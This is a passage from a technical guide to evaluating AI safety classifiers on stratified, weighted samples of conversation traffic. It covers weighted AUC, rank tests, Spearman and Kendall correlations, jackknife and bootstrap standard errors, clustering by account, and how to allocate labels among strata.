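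Dey and Zipunnikov calculated both versions for 3,069 older participants in a US health survey, 321 of whom died within five years. Total physical activity predicted death with an unweighted AUC of 0.75 and a weighted AUC of 0.80 by either method. For age, the two methods gave weighted AUCs of 0.77 and 0.76. Their rank formula doesn't account for ties, which may explain the gap, since many participants have the same age in years. They also define the AUC as the larger of A and 1 − A, so it can't fall below 0.5. A safety team should report A itself, or it won't notice a classifier that ranks conversations backwards.

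In their simulations, the unweighted AUC became more biased relative to the weighted ones as the sampling increasingly favoured strata with high AUCs. But when they also replaced some observations with extreme outliers, the unweighted estimate sometimes did better. They suspect this was because some of the outliers had large weights. A wrong label on a heavily weighted conversation could distort a weighted AUC in a similar way.

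### What a rank test tests

Lumley and Scott (2013), in *Two-sample rank tests under complex sampling*, worked out how to run a rank test on survey data. In an earlier version, Lumley and Scott (2012) noted that even researchers who otherwise respected the sampling design were using ordinary unweighted rank tests. Their method has three steps:

1. Estimate the population's distribution of scores from the weighted sample, and read each conversation's rank from it.
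2. Take the weighted mean rank of each class, and subtract one from the other.
3. Divide the difference by a standard error that reflects the strata, clusters and weights, and compare the result with what chance would produce.

The R package *survey* includes this test. According to its manual page, R Project's *Design-based rank tests*, the ranks depend on the weights but the null hypothesis does not, and the tests are not exact in small samples, unlike traditional rank tests. Users can replace the rank with any function of it. If the function is 1 for the top 0.1% of traffic and 0 for the rest, the statistic becomes the true positive rate minus the false positive rate at the threshold that flags the top 0.1%. For a classifier that must run at a low false positive rate, this difference is often more relevant than the average over all ranks.

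The null hypothesis is that harmful and benign conversations have the same distribution of scores. Nobody deploys a classifier for which that is true, so rejecting it is not very informative. With 500 harmful and 2,000 benign conversations from simple random samples, the ordinary Wilcoxon test rejects at the 5% level once the AUC reaches about 0.53, so a useless classifier could pass. A failure to reject is no more informative on its own. In *Parameters behind “nonparametric” statistics*, Newson (2002) writes that the most common single mistake naive medical researchers make is to treat a large p-value from a small sample as proof of the null. A confidence interval for the AUC addresses both problems because it shows which values fit the data.

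Harmful and benign conversations can also have different score distributions when the AUC is 0.5. Suppose half of the harmful conversations score above every benign one, and the other half, which are well disguised, score below every benign one. The AUC is exactly 0.5, but a high threshold would catch half of the harmful conversations with no false positives. The ordinary Wilcoxon test is unreliable for testing the AUC here, because it calculates its standard error as if the distributions were equal. With many more benign than harmful conversations, the true standard error is √3 times the calculated one, and a test at the 5% level wrongly rejects an AUC of 0.5 about a quarter of the time.

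Lin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the Mann‐Whitney‐Wilcoxon rank sum test to survey data*, consider the null of equal distributions too restrictive for comparing the centres of two groups. Their survey version tests for equal mean ranks instead, and they report major differences from Lumley and Scott's results on real and simulated data. By the identity above, equal mean ranks are equivalent to an AUC of 0.5. If a team must test whether a classifier does better than chance, this is the appropriate null.

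*An extension of the Wilcoxon Rank-Sum test for complex sample survey data* (Natarajan et al., 2012) derives a weighted Wilcoxon test from a proportional-odds model, a form of logistic regression for ordered categories. With independent, equally weighted data, one standard test for a group effect in this model is identical to the Wilcoxon test, so the method uses the survey version of that regression test. It scores the categories with the weighted midranks defined above, and the numerator of the test statistic is zero exactly when the weighted AUC is 0.5. The null hypothesis is again that the two groups have the same distribution.

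Lipsitz compared people with and without health insurance among 25,388 respondents to a US survey of medical spending. Accounting for the survey design cut the test statistic for education from 960 to 448 but raised the statistic for body mass index from 0.5 to 3.4, which moved its p-value from 0.47 to 0.07. Ignoring the design can therefore make the evidence for a difference look stronger or weaker than it is. The method suits scores with few levels because the model needs a separate parameter for almost every distinct value, and Lipsitz says that 25,000 of them would exhaust the software's memory. An evaluator with continuous classifier scores would have to group them first or use Lumley and Scott's test.

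Saegusa's *Mann-Whitney Test for Two-phase Stratified Sampling* adapts the test to two-phase studies, the kind that Huang analysed. The first phase is a random sample from an infinite population, such as a month of traffic, and the second is a stratified subsample drawn without replacement, such as the labelled conversations. The statistic is the weighted AUC with product weights. Its variance under the null has two parts, a constant 1/12 from the first phase and a part from the subsampling. Saegusa estimates the second part by copying the sampled observations until they fill each stratum, then repeatedly drawing new subsamples from the copies. A team that only wants the AUC for the month it sampled doesn't need the first part, because that month's traffic is then the whole population.

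Saegusa compares this test with van Elteren's, an older method that sums Mann–Whitney statistics calculated within each stratum. In the simulations, the two groups had the same distribution overall but differed within strata. Saegusa's test rejected between 3.7% and 6.0% of the time, close to the intended 5%. Van Elteren's rejected between 63% and 99.9% of the time when the strata had different sampling rates, and at most 1.2% of the time when the rates were equal. Van Elteren's test addresses a different hypothesis, that the groups have the same distribution within every stratum. Stratum-by-stratum tests, like an average of stratum AUCs, leave out pairs whose members come from different strata.

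### Ranks calculated without the weights

A weighted rank test uses the weights twice, first to compute the ranks and then to take their means. A common shortcut is to compute the ranks with an ordinary ranking function and weight only the means. *Ranks in survey data* (Lumley, 2023) tries this shortcut in a one-sample test of whether values are symmetric around zero. The population has 10,000 values with a true mean signed rank of about zero, and the sampling strongly favours high values. Ignoring the weights altogether gives a result 25 standard errors from zero, compared with 0.7 for the shortcut and 0.8 for fully weighted ranks. Lumley calls it disappointing that the shortcut works so well, but adds that more can go wrong in a two-sample test.

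The shortcut can work in a test of equal distributions because a rank from a skewed sample is still a function of the score. Under the null hypothesis that harmful and benign conversations have the same distribution of scores, the weighted mean of any fixed function of the score should be about the same in both classes, so the difference in weighted mean rank stays near zero.

An estimate of the AUC has to be right even when the null is false. In the worked example, unweighted ranks with weighted means give an AUC of 0.881 instead of 0.875, but the error can be much larger under a different sampling design. Suppose reviewers had concentrated on uncertain cases, so that 25% of the labelled conversations had low scores, 60% had middle scores and 15% had high ones. The traffic is unchanged, and the design weights still recover the correct score distribution for each class. Weighted ranks still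 give 0.875. The unweighted midranks, however, become 0.125, 0.55 and 0.925, and the difference between the weighted means is 0.515, so the estimated AUC is 1.015, above the maximum possible value of 1. As Lumley points out, unweighted ranks depend on the sampling design and so do not estimate a well-defined property of the population.

Ties also need care. The code in *Ranks in survey data* gives each observation half its own weight and then takes an unweighted average over tied observations. If tied conversations have very different weights, the result depends on the order in which they are stored. Weighted midranks avoid this problem.

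### Graded harm

If reviewers grade the severity of harm instead of just marking its presence, a team may want to know whether worse conversations get higher scores. A common measure is Spearman's rank correlation. It replaces each conversation's score and severity grade with ranks, r and q, and calculates the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between them. The weighted version uses weighted ranks, then a weighted Pearson correlation:

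ρ = Σ w(r − r̄)(q − q̄) / √[ Σ w(r − r̄)² × Σ w(q − q̄)² ]

where r̄ and q̄ are weighted means, both ½ when the ranks are midranks. Here are five invented harmful conversations. An old filter flagged the first three, which therefore have small weights, and missed the other two.

| Conversation | Score | Severity | Weight | Score rank | Severity rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 3 | 10 | 0.950 | 0.775 |
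| B | 0.80 | 2 | 10 | 0.850 | 0.500 |
| C | 0.60 | 1 | 10 | 0.750 | 0.225 |
| D | 0.30 | 1 | 35 | 0.525 | 0.225 |
| E | 0.10 | 3 | 35 | 0.175 | 0.775 |

Weighting changes the correlation from 0.16 to −0.39, because E, which is severe and has the lowest score, represents 35 conversations in traffic.

The R package *wCorr* calculates a weighted Spearman correlation (American Institutes for Research, *Weighted Correlations*, 2023). *wCorr Formulas* (Bailey, Emad and colleagues, 2023) describes the package's methods and says that no version of this statistic is commonly accepted. The package ranks an untied observation by the total weight of the observations below it plus all of its own weight, where a midrank would add only half of its own weight. When all the weights are equal, this shifts every rank by the same amount, so the correlation stays the same. In the table above, it changes the correlation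 from −0.39 to −0.50. The difference shrinks in larger samples where no single conversation has much of the total weight, but anyone who reports a weighted Spearman correlation should state which ranking rule they used.

Bailey and colleagues tested the package on samples that over-represented observations whose two values were close together, which exaggerates the agreement between the variables. The weighted correlation approached the population's Spearman correlation as the sample grew to 10,000, and its error was always lower than the unweighted correlation's. They caution that unweighted correlations are still consistent under some designs.

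The five conversations in the table are deliberately all harmful. If a correlation with severity also includes benign conversations, with a severity of zero, it is almost unaffected by how the classifier orders the harmful ones. Suppose that 0.2% of traffic is harmful and that three severity grades are equally common among harmful conversations. More than 99.9% of the pairs that differ in severity then consist of a benign conversation and a harmful one, so the correlation over all traffic is close to what a harmful-or-benign label would give. A team that wants to know about severity should calculate the correlation among harmful conversations only, keeping their design weights.

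Choosing weights can also be harder when some accounts contribute many conversations. *Between- and Within-Cluster Spearman Rank Correlations* (2024) separates the association between clusters (whether clusters with higher values of one variable tend to have higher values of the other) from the association within them (whether the two variables rise together inside a cluster). It allows clusters to be weighted equally regardless of size. Weighting accounts equally would stop one prolific attacker from dominating the result, but it would also change the target of estimation from conversations to accounts.

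Some evaluators may prefer a polychoric correlation, which assumes that two sets of ordered grades come from dividing two normally distributed variables into categories. *Robust Estimation of Polychoric Correlation for Complex Survey Designs* (2026) feeds a weighted table of counts into software written for unweighted data. The estimate is properly weighted, but the study does not use the software's standard errors because they ignore the survey weights. Anyone who adapts ordinary correlation software this way has the same problem.

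### Kendall's tau and Somers' D

Two other rank statistics are closer to the AUC because they are also based on pairs. A pair of conversations is concordant if the more severe one has the higher score, and discordant if it has the lower score. Kendall's tau-a is the probability that a random pair is concordant minus the probability that it is discordant. Somers' D is the same difference calculated only over pairs that differ in severity. Newson defines it as a ratio of two tau-a values, and here the denominator has to be the tau-a of severity with itself.

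In the table of five conversations, eight pairs differ in severity. Five are concordant and three discordant, so the unweighted Somers' D is 2/8, or 0.25. Weighting each pair by the product of its two conversations' weights gives totals of 1,000 concordant and 1,925 discordant, so the weighted value is −0.32. Unlike the Spearman correlation, this value can be read directly as a statement about pairs. If two harmful conversations from this traffic differ in severity, the worse one has the higher score 34% of the time. As with the AUC, the product of the weights is an approximation when draws are not independent. Newson prefers these statistics to Spearman's partly because they are differences between probabilities, and also cites an argument that their confidence intervals are more reliable.

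For a harmful-or-benign label, Somers' D is the probability that a harmful conversation scores higher than a benign one minus the probability that it scores lower. This equals 2 × AUC − 1, which is the AUC rescaled to run from −1 to 1, and it does not depend on the base rate.

Stata's *somersd* package calculates these statistics and their confidence intervals, and Newson (2006), in *Efficient Calculation of Jackknife Confidence Intervals for Rank Statistics*, describes a fast algorithm for doing so. On a desktop computer of the time, the algorithm took 51 seconds for 65,536 observations, while comparing every pair directly took almost 12 hours. The paper's weighted tau-a divides by the number of pairs in the sample instead of by their total weight, so doubling all the weights would quadruple it, but this extra factor cancels in Somers' D.

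### Spearman's correlation depends on the base rate

With a binary label, the weighted Spearman correlation is a function of the AUC and the base rate, provided that the scores are continuous. The derivation takes three steps:

1. The label has only two midranks, (1 − p)/2 for benign and 1 − p/2 for harmful. They are ½ apart, so their standard deviation is ½√(p(1 − p)).
2. The ranks of continuous scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their standard deviation is 1/√12.
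3. The covariance between the two sets of ranks is p(1 − p) × ½ × the difference between the classes' mean score ranks. That difference is AUC − ½.

Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

ρ = 2√(3p(1 − p)) × (AUC − ½)

The same approach gives Kendall's tau-a as 4p(1 − p)(AUC − ½), which Dey and Zipunnikov also derive. Tau-b, which Newson says people quote more often, rescales tau-a for ties and equals √(2p(1 − p)) × (2 × AUC − 1). The table shows all of these correlations for a classifier with an AUC of 0.875, along with the Spearman correlation of a perfect classifier.

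| Base rate | Spearman | Kendall's tau-a | Kendall's tau-b | Somers' D | Spearman if the AUC were 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.375 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 10% | 0.39 | 0.135 | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| 1% | 0.13 | 0.015 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| 0.2% | 0.06 | 0.003 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.08 |

A Spearman correlation of 0.65 on a balanced test set becomes 0.06 on traffic where 0.2% of conversations are harmful, even if each class keeps exactly the same scores. The balanced figure therefore does not apply to traffic, even when the AUC does. A perfect classifier would get only 0.08 on that traffic, so 0.06 does not mean the classifier is bad. If the scores have few ties, inverting the formula gives the AUC from the base rate and the Spearman correlation on a balanced set.

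Ties change the result because they reduce the spread of the score ranks. The worked example has an AUC of 0.875 and a base rate of 0.2%. Its Spearman correlation is 0.17 because 96% of the traffic shares the low score. With equal numbers of harmful and benign conversations, the correlation would be 0.74. Two classifiers with the same AUC on the same traffic can therefore have quite different Spearman correlations just because one gives coarser scores.

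Dey and Zipunnikov propose a correlation that depends less on the base rate than Spearman's does. It assumes that the binary label comes from cutting a hidden continuous variable at a threshold, and that this variable and the score are jointly normal after suitable rescaling. An AUC of 0.8 then corresponds to a hidden correlation of about 0.6 at a base rate of 50% and 0.4 at 1%, whereas Spearman's falls from 0.52 to 0.10. What their paper calls a Spearman correlation differs from the one defined here because it uses plain cumulative shares instead of midranks. For a binary label, it equals 1.5 when the base rate is 50% and the classifier is guessing. It works as an intermediate step in their formulas for the AUC, but it is unsuitable for reporting as a correlation.

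## Standard errors, clusters and rare harmful cases

The weighted AUC of 0.875 in the three-stratum example comes from a single sample. If reviewers repeated the sampling plan, they would label different conversations and get a somewhat different estimate. The standard error measures how much the estimate typically varies between repetitions. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors from the estimate gives the usual 95% confidence interval. An interval's coverage is the share of repetitions in which it contains the population AUC, so a 95% interval with 80% coverage is too narrow.

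The usual formula for the standard error of an AUC ignores weights. It measures how much the harmful conversations vary in the share of benign ones they outscore, does the same for the benign class, and divides each result by the number of conversations in that class. For the example's 510 harmful and 2,370 benign conversations, it gives 0.0075. The correct figure, calculated below, is about 0.044, almost six times as large. The formula treats the 510 harmful conversations as equally informative, but the ten from the borderline stratum carry half of the harmful weight.

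Many evaluators use a bootstrap instead. The ordinary version draws 2,880 conversations with replacement from the 2,880 in the sample, recalculates the AUC, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. The spread of the results estimates the standard error. If each conversation keeps its design weight, the estimate here is about 0.04, which is reasonable. The ordinary bootstrap gives the wrong standard error when the sampling plan draws conversations in groups, because it resamples them as if each had been drawn separately.

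### Clusters in AI traffic

The most obvious cluster in AI traffic is the account, because one person's conversations tend to share a subject and a style, and often an attack technique. A session, meaning several conversations in one sitting, is a smaller cluster within an account. Conversations that use the same attack template also form a cluster, which can span accounts because hundreds of people may paste the same jailbreak with a different request at the end.

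Suppose a team labels 1,000 harmful conversations, 20 from each of 50 accounts. Let ρ be the correlation between two conversations from the same account in the quantity being averaged, which for an AUC is roughly the share of benign conversations that each harmful one outscores. With m conversations per account, clustering multiplies the variance by about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If ρ is 0.3, the factor is 6.7, so the 1,000 conversations give about as much precision as 149 independent ones. Labelling 100 per account instead of 20 would take five times the work and raise the equivalent number only to 163. The ordinary bootstrap ignores the clustering and would report a standard error less than half the correct one.

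Whether the standard error has to allow for clustering depends on how the team drew the sample and what it wants to conclude. If code picked accounts first, the account is the sampling unit, and the standard error should be clustered by account. If code picked conversations individually, the standard error of the AUC for that month's traffic needs no correction for accounts, however alike their conversations are, because the only randomness is in which conversations the code picked. But a team that wants to know how the classifier will do next month, when other accounts and templates will be active, should treat this month's accounts as a sample too. Where a template spans several accounts, a cautious choice is to merge those accounts into one cluster.

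### The stratified jackknife

The stratified jackknife drops one cluster at a time and measures how far the AUC moves. Let stratum h contain a_h sampled clusters. The steps are:

1. Drop cluster j from stratum h by setting its weights to zero.
2. Multiply the weights of the other clusters in that stratum by a_h / (a_h − 1), so that they still represent the whole stratum. Leave the other strata alone.
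3. Recalculate the weighted AUC, and call it A₋ₕⱼ.
4. Repeat for every cluster in every stratum, then combine the squared changes:

Variance = Σₕ [(aₕ − 1)/aₕ] × Σⱼ (A₋ₕⱼ − A)²

The standard error is the square root of the estimated variance. If the sampling plan has several stages, such as accounts and then conversations, only the first-stage units need to be dropped, because the differences between them already include the variation from later stages.

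In the three-stratum example, reviewers drew conversations individually, so each is its own cluster. Nearly all the variance comes from the borderline stratum:

| Dropped from the borderline stratum | How many | AUC after dropping one | Total of squared changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, low score | 4 | 0.895 | 0.00171 |
| Harmful, middle score | 3 | 0.869 | 0.00009 |
| Harmful, high score | 3 | 0.868 | 0.00012 |
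| Benign | 970 | 0.875 | under 0.00001 |

The ordinary and flagged strata, which hold 1,900 labels, add about 0.00001 to the variance, less than 1% of the total. The standard error is therefore √0.00193, or 0.044, and the 95% interval runs from 0.79 to 0.96.

Suppose reviewers instead draw 196 of the 19,600 accounts that had borderline conversations, and label all five from each. The weights are still 100. If the ten harmful conversations came from ten different accounts, the standard error stays at 0.044. But suppose they came from two accounts, one with all four low scores and one middle score, and the other with the remaining five. Dropping the first account raises the AUC to 0.973 and dropping the second lowers it to 0.837, so the standard error becomes 0.105. The ordinary bootstrap would give about 0.04 in both cases because it doesn't use the account labels.

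The formula assumes that the sample contains only a small fraction of each stratum's clusters. When that fraction, f, is large, the formula overstates the stratum's part of the variance, and multiplying that part by 1 − f corrects it. Reviewers labelled half of the conversations in the flagged stratum, but the correction makes almost no difference in this example.

Standard errors can also be calculated from formulas, without resampling. Huang derived one for stratified samples in *Evaluating and comparing biomarkers*, and argued that it could help researchers design more efficient studies. For true and false positive rates, Wadekar and Reiter point to Taylor-series approximations, which are available in the R package *survey*. The same approximation gives a standard error of 0.042 for the example's AUC. For the true positive rate at the higher threshold, it gives 8 percentage points, so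 the weighted rate of 55% has an interval from 39% to 71%. A team choosing a threshold would need to know this interval, which the AUC does not provide.

### The rescaling bootstrap

The jackknife needs one recalculation per cluster, which becomes slow with hundreds of thousands of accounts. The Rao–Wu rescaling bootstrap lets the evaluator choose the number of recalculations, B. In each one, it draws aₕ − 1 clusters with replacement from the aₕ in each stratum. If a cluster comes up k times, every conversation in it gets the weight

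w × k × aₕ / (aₕ − 1)

and a cluster that does not come up gets zero. The variance is the ordinary sample variance of the B resulting AUCs. According to Girard, in *The Rao-Wu Rescaling Bootstrap*, Statistics Canada uses this bootstrap and no other for its production surveys. An agency can publish the adjusted weights as extra columns in a data file, and anyone can then calculate a standard error by rerunning an analysis once per column.

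The bootstrap draws one cluster fewer than the stratum contains because drawing all aₕ clusters and leaving the weights unscaled would shrink each stratum's contribution to the estimated variance to (aₕ − 1)/aₕ of its correct value. The error is negligible with 500 accounts in a stratum. With two clusters, the variance is half what it should be, and a nominal 95% interval covers the true value only about 83% of the time, even if everything else is ideal.

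### How the methods perform

Iparragirre and colleagues compared these methods on a simulated population of 100,000 units, divided into five strata of 20 clusters, with 1,000 units per cluster. The population AUC was 0.795. They sampled 2, 4, 8 or 10 clusters per stratum, for roughly 1,700 or 3,400 units in total, and repeated each design 500 times with 1,000 bootstrap replicates per run.

The jackknife and the rescaling bootstrap gave almost identical standard errors, and their coverage was closest to the nominal level. The unscaled version that draws all aₕ clusters had coverage that was too low when there were few clusters per stratum, and the ordinary bootstrap did worst. Doubling the number of units while holding the number of clusters fixed slightly improved coverage for the other three methods but worsened it for the ordinary bootstrap, which treated the extra units as independent.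 The gap between the methods shrank as the number of clusters per stratum grew.

Their data from a US health survey show the same pattern. The sample had 5,002 people in 15 strata of two clusters each, and the outcome was diabetes. For a model with an AUC of 0.804, the rescaling bootstrap gave an interval of 0.786 to 0.823, and the unscaled version gave 0.791 to 0.817. The second interval is about 70% as wide as the first, as expected when the variance is halved. The ordinary bootstrap, which ignores clusters, gave 0.785 to 0.824. This is no narrower than the correct intervals, so ignoring clusters does not always make an interval visibly too narrow.

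The ordinary bootstrap also did well in some comparisons of two models on the same sample. When the models had equal AUCs, its false positive rate was closer to the nominal level than that of the jackknife or the rescaling bootstrap. Iparragirre and colleagues suspected that this was an artefact of the variables used. Each model included one variable that the other lacked, and those two variables had the same correlations with everything else, including the variables that defined the strata and clusters. The design therefore affected both AUCs in the same way, and its effect could cancel in the difference between them. To test this, they made one variable strongly correlated with most of the others and the other uncorrelated with all of them. The ordinary bootstrap then underestimated the variance and found too many differences.

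Comparing a new safety classifier with the one whose flags defined the strata looks more like the second case. The choice of method can also change the test's conclusion. For two diabetes models with AUCs of 0.798 and 0.802, the p-value was 0.15 with the jackknife, 0.14 with the rescaling bootstrap, 0.32 with the ordinary bootstrap and 0.03 with the unscaled bootstrap. Iparragirre lists two comparison functions in the R package, `ht.paired` for two models on one sample and `ht.indep` for independent samples.

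Yao's earlier work, *Estimation of ROC Curve with Complex Survey Data*, examined the accuracy of the jackknife and of balanced repeated replication, a method for designs with two clusters per stratum. Each replicate keeps one cluster from every stratum, chosen in a balanced pattern, and doubles its weight. Few companies would sample their traffic with two clusters per stratum, though this design could suit an evaluation that pairs similar business customers and draws from each pair.

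With so few clusters, the multiplier of 1.96 is in principle too small. *Negative-Control Calibration and E-Value Bounding of Cancer-Survivor Mortality Contrasts*, a medical study, used the stratified jackknife for the survival-data counterpart of the AUC and took its multiplier from a t distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of clusters minus the number of strata. Ten clusters in five strata give five degrees of freedom and a multiplier of 2.57. This adjustment does not help in the two-account example above, because the degrees of freedom are calculated from thousands of clusters when only two of them have much influence on the estimate.

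The simulation by Iparragirre and colleagues is reassuring about clusters, but it provides little evidence about rare harm because half of its population were positives, so every cluster had plenty of both classes. In traffic where 0.2% of conversations are harmful, most clusters contain no harmful conversations.

### Effective sample size

A quick way to spot trouble is to calculate the effective sample size of each class:

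n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

The harmful class in the example has ten labels with weight 100 and 500 with weight 2, so n_eff is 2,000² / 102,000, or about 39. Its 510 labels give about as much precision as 39 equally weighted ones. The benign class has 2,370 labels and an effective size of about 1,095, so the harmful class mainly limits the precision of the AUC estimate, which a single n_eff pooled across both classes would hide.

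The formula comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish, who showed that unequal weights raise the variance of a mean by a proportion equal to the squared coefficient of variation of the weights (their variance divided by their squared mean). Here that proportion is 12, so the variance is 13 times as large, and 510/13 is 39. Kish assumed that the observations have about the same variance whatever their weight. Little and Vartivarian explain in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?* that the approximation is good when the groups that determine the weights are only weakly related to the outcome. *A design effect measure for calibration weighting in single-stage samples* calls Kish's measure informative only under special circumstances.

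Safety samples do not meet those conditions, because strata built from flags are closely related to the scores. In the example, 40% of the harmful borderline conversations have low scores, against 5% of the harmful flagged ones. The heavily weighted conversations are therefore also the most variable. About 23 equally weighted harmful conversations would give the same jackknife variance of 0.00193, so even an effective sample size of 39 is optimistic. The effective sample size also ignores clusters. A small value is a useful warning, but the measure cannot replace a standard error.

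### Harmful conversations that the sample missed

The reviewers found nothing harmful among the 900 ordinary conversations they labelled. If they had found one harmful conversation with a low classifier score, the AUC would have fallen to 0.743, the effective size of the harmful class would have dropped from 39 to 8, and the jackknife standard error would have risen from 0.044 to 0.134. A sample that happens to include no such conversation therefore gives a higher AUC and a narrower confidence interval than one that includes it.

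A stratum of 900,000 conversations may still contain some harmful ones even if a sample of 900 contains none. If a share q of the stratum is harmful, the chance of missing them all is (1 − q)⁹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when q is about 3/900. The 95% upper bound is therefore about 3,000 harmful conversations in the stratum, more than the weighted estimate of 2,000 for all the traffic.

| Harmful conversations in the ordinary stratum | Chance that 900 labels include none | AUC if they all have low scores |
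|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.875 |
| 300 | 74% | 0.823 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.743 |
| 3,000 | 5% | 0.638 |

The last row is a bad case, not a forecast. If all 3,000 harmful examples had high scores, the AUC would be 0.947, but low scores are more plausible because an old filter and a topic label both missed these examples.

Resampling cannot measure this uncertainty. Bootstrap replicates contain only conversations already in the sample, so none includes a harmful conversation from the ordinary stratum, and the jackknife only removes conversations. If the third row of the table is the truth, more than a third of samples would contain no harmful conversations from the ordinary stratum. A typical interval from one of those samples, 0.79 to 0.96, would exclude the true AUC of 0.743.

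Lawyers face the same problem when they search millions of documents for a lawsuit and want to estimate recall (the true positive rate), the share of relevant documents that the search retrieved. The few relevant documents it missed are scattered through a very large unretrieved segment. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns that a small sample of that segment may contain none of them, making recall look perfect, which gives people who evaluate their own search a perverse incentive to sample less. In one of the paper's scenarios, the search retrieves 1,000 relevant documents and leaves 3,000 among 100,000 others, so the true recall is 0.25. With 100 labels in each segment, the average estimate is 0.31. About one sample in twenty includes no relevant documents from the unretrieved segment, which puts estimated recall at 100%.

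Webber tested nine kinds of interval for recall and found that those based on a normal distribution were unreliable when relevant documents were very rare. The recommended Bayesian method starts with a prior distribution for the number of relevant documents in each segment and updates it with the sample. It then draws 40,000 pairs of totals from the updated distributions, calculates recall for each pair and reports the middle 95%. The interval therefore allows for the chance that a segment contains relevant documents even when none appeared in the sample.

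An evaluator could adapt this to the AUC by drawing the number of harmful conversations in each stratum, but when a stratum's sample contains none, the result depends mostly on the prior. For the ordinary stratum, the prior that Webber prefers implies about 500 unseen harmful conversations on average. A uniform prior, which treats every possible total as equally likely, implies about 1,000. The evaluator would also have to assume how the classifier scores these unseen conversations, because the sample has no evidence about that. Reporting the table above alongside the estimate is less elegant, but the assumptions behind it are easier to see.

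### Intervals when the AUC is near 1

A symmetric interval can extend above 1, the largest possible AUC. In the two-account example, with a standard error of 0.105, it goes from 0.67 to 1.08. The underlying problem is that an estimate near 1 can be too high by more than it can be too low, and cutting the interval off at 1 doesn't solve this.

A common way to keep the interval from exceeding 1 is to build it on the log-odds scale and convert it back. The log-odds of an AUC of A is ln[A/(1 − A)], and its standard error is approximately the ordinary one divided by A(1 − A). This gives an interval from 0.52 to 0.98 in the two-account example. With the original standard error of 0.044, it gives 0.76 to 0.94 instead of 0.79 to 0.96. The lower end drops by about 0.03, which is more than many differences between classifiers. Iparragirre and colleagues also define an interval from the percentiles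 of the bootstrap AUCs, which cannot exceed 1 either.

All of these fail if every harmful conversation in the sample scores above every benign one. The estimate and every replicate are then exactly 1, so the standard error is zero. The standard interval for a proportion has the same defect. Webber notes that it runs from zero to zero if a sample contains no positives. For samples of 20, the average coverage of this nominal 95% interval was 85%, and coverage fell almost to zero for extreme proportions. Two alternatives, the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals, had average coverage of just over 95%.

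Proportions also offer a way out for the AUC. Take any threshold fixed before the evaluation. Whenever a harmful conversation is above it and a benign one is below it, the pair is in the right order, so

AUC ≥ true positive rate × (1 − false positive rate)

Suppose simple random samples of 100 harmful and 1,000 benign conversations all fall on the correct side of the threshold. With 97.5% confidence for each, the true positive rate is at least 96.4% and the false positive rate is at most 0.4%. The AUC is therefore at least 0.96 with 95% confidence. This bound assumes that the harmful conversations are a random sample of all harmful traffic, which is doubtful when the sample from some stratum contains no harmful conversations.

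### Trimming large weights

Since a few large weights cause most of the variance, survey statisticians sometimes trim them, for example by capping every weight at some multiple of the median. This lowers the variance but biases the estimate, because the trimmed observations now represent fewer members of the population than they should. The goal is to reduce the mean squared error, which is the variance plus the squared bias. *Approaches to Improving Survey-Weighted Estimates* (Chen, Elliott and colleagues, 2017) reviews trimming and other ways to recover the precision lost to weighting, including models for the weights.

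In the next table, the harmful weights from the three-stratum example are capped and the benign weights are unchanged. The bias is calculated as if the sample's proportions matched the traffic exactly.

| Largest harmful weight | Effective size | AUC | Bias | Standard error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (no trimming) | 39 | 0.875 | 0 | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| 50 | 83 | 0.905 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.043 |
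| 20 | 240 | 0.936 | 0.061 | 0.016 | 0.063 |
| 2 (all equal) | 510 | 0.963 | 0.088 | 0.005 | 0.088 |

Halving the largest weight barely helps, and heavier trimming makes the estimate worse while making it look more precise. The last row has the smallest standard error and the largest effective sample size, but its AUC is 0.963, the same misleading value that comes from weighting only the benign class. Trimming works best when the heavily weighted observations resemble the rest. In a safety sample, they are often the classifier's misses, so trimming their weights usually raises the estimated AUC.

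An evaluator who trims weights should therefore set the cap before seeing the labels. If reviewers find one harmful conversation among the 900 ordinary ones, its weight of 1,000 will look like an outlier. Capping that weight at 100 would raise the AUC from 0.743 to 0.856, but the conversation is the only direct evidence of what the classifier misses in 90% of the traffic.

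## Choosing which conversations to label

Large weights are best dealt with before labeling starts. A company can run its classifier, its old filter and a topic model over all its traffic, but expert reviewers can read only a few thousand conversations. This is two-phase sampling, with the outputs of these tools as phase one and the expert labels as phase two. The phase-one outputs can guide which conversations the experts label and later make the estimate more precise.

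### Dividing the labels among strata

Proportional allocation gives each stratum the same share of the labels as it has of the traffic. This usually gives a more precise estimate than a simple random sample. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) explains that in a simple random sample, chance decides how many units come from each stratum, and this adds variance. But when harm is rare, both kinds of sample contain few harmful conversations. In the three-stratum example, a proportional sample of 2,880 conversations would include about six harmful ones.

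Neyman allocation minimises the variance for a fixed number of labels, n. It gives stratum h

nₕ = n × NₕSₕ / Σₖ NₖSₖ

where Nₕ is the stratum's size and Sₕ is the standard deviation, within the stratum, of the quantity to be averaged. Large and varied strata get more labels. *Efficient estimation of weighted treatment effects under two-phase sampling* (2025) states when simpler rules are just as good: proportional allocation is optimal only if the standard deviation is the same in every stratum, and equal numbers per stratum are optimal only if size times standard deviation is.

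An AUC is not an average over conversations, but in large samples its error behaves like the error of one. The quantity to use is each conversation's influence on the AUC:

Harmful: (share of benign conversations it outscores − AUC) / N₁
Benign: (share of harmful conversations that outscore it − AUC) / N₀

Ties count as one half. The example has 2,000 harmful and 998,000 benign conversations, so a harmful one can have hundreds of times as much influence on the AUC estimate as a benign one. The share of labels a stratum should get therefore depends mostly on how many harmful conversations it contains and how far their ranks are from the average.

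The table compares five ways to allocate the 2,880 labels. The standard errors come from the large-sample formula, assuming that the ordinary stratum contains either no harmful conversations, as the sample suggested, or 300 with low scores.

| Plan | Ordinary | Borderline | Flagged | Standard error, none hidden | Standard error, 300 hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 900 | 980 | 1,000 | 0.042 | 0.089 |
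| Proportional | 2,592 | 282 | 6 | 0.086 | 0.089 |
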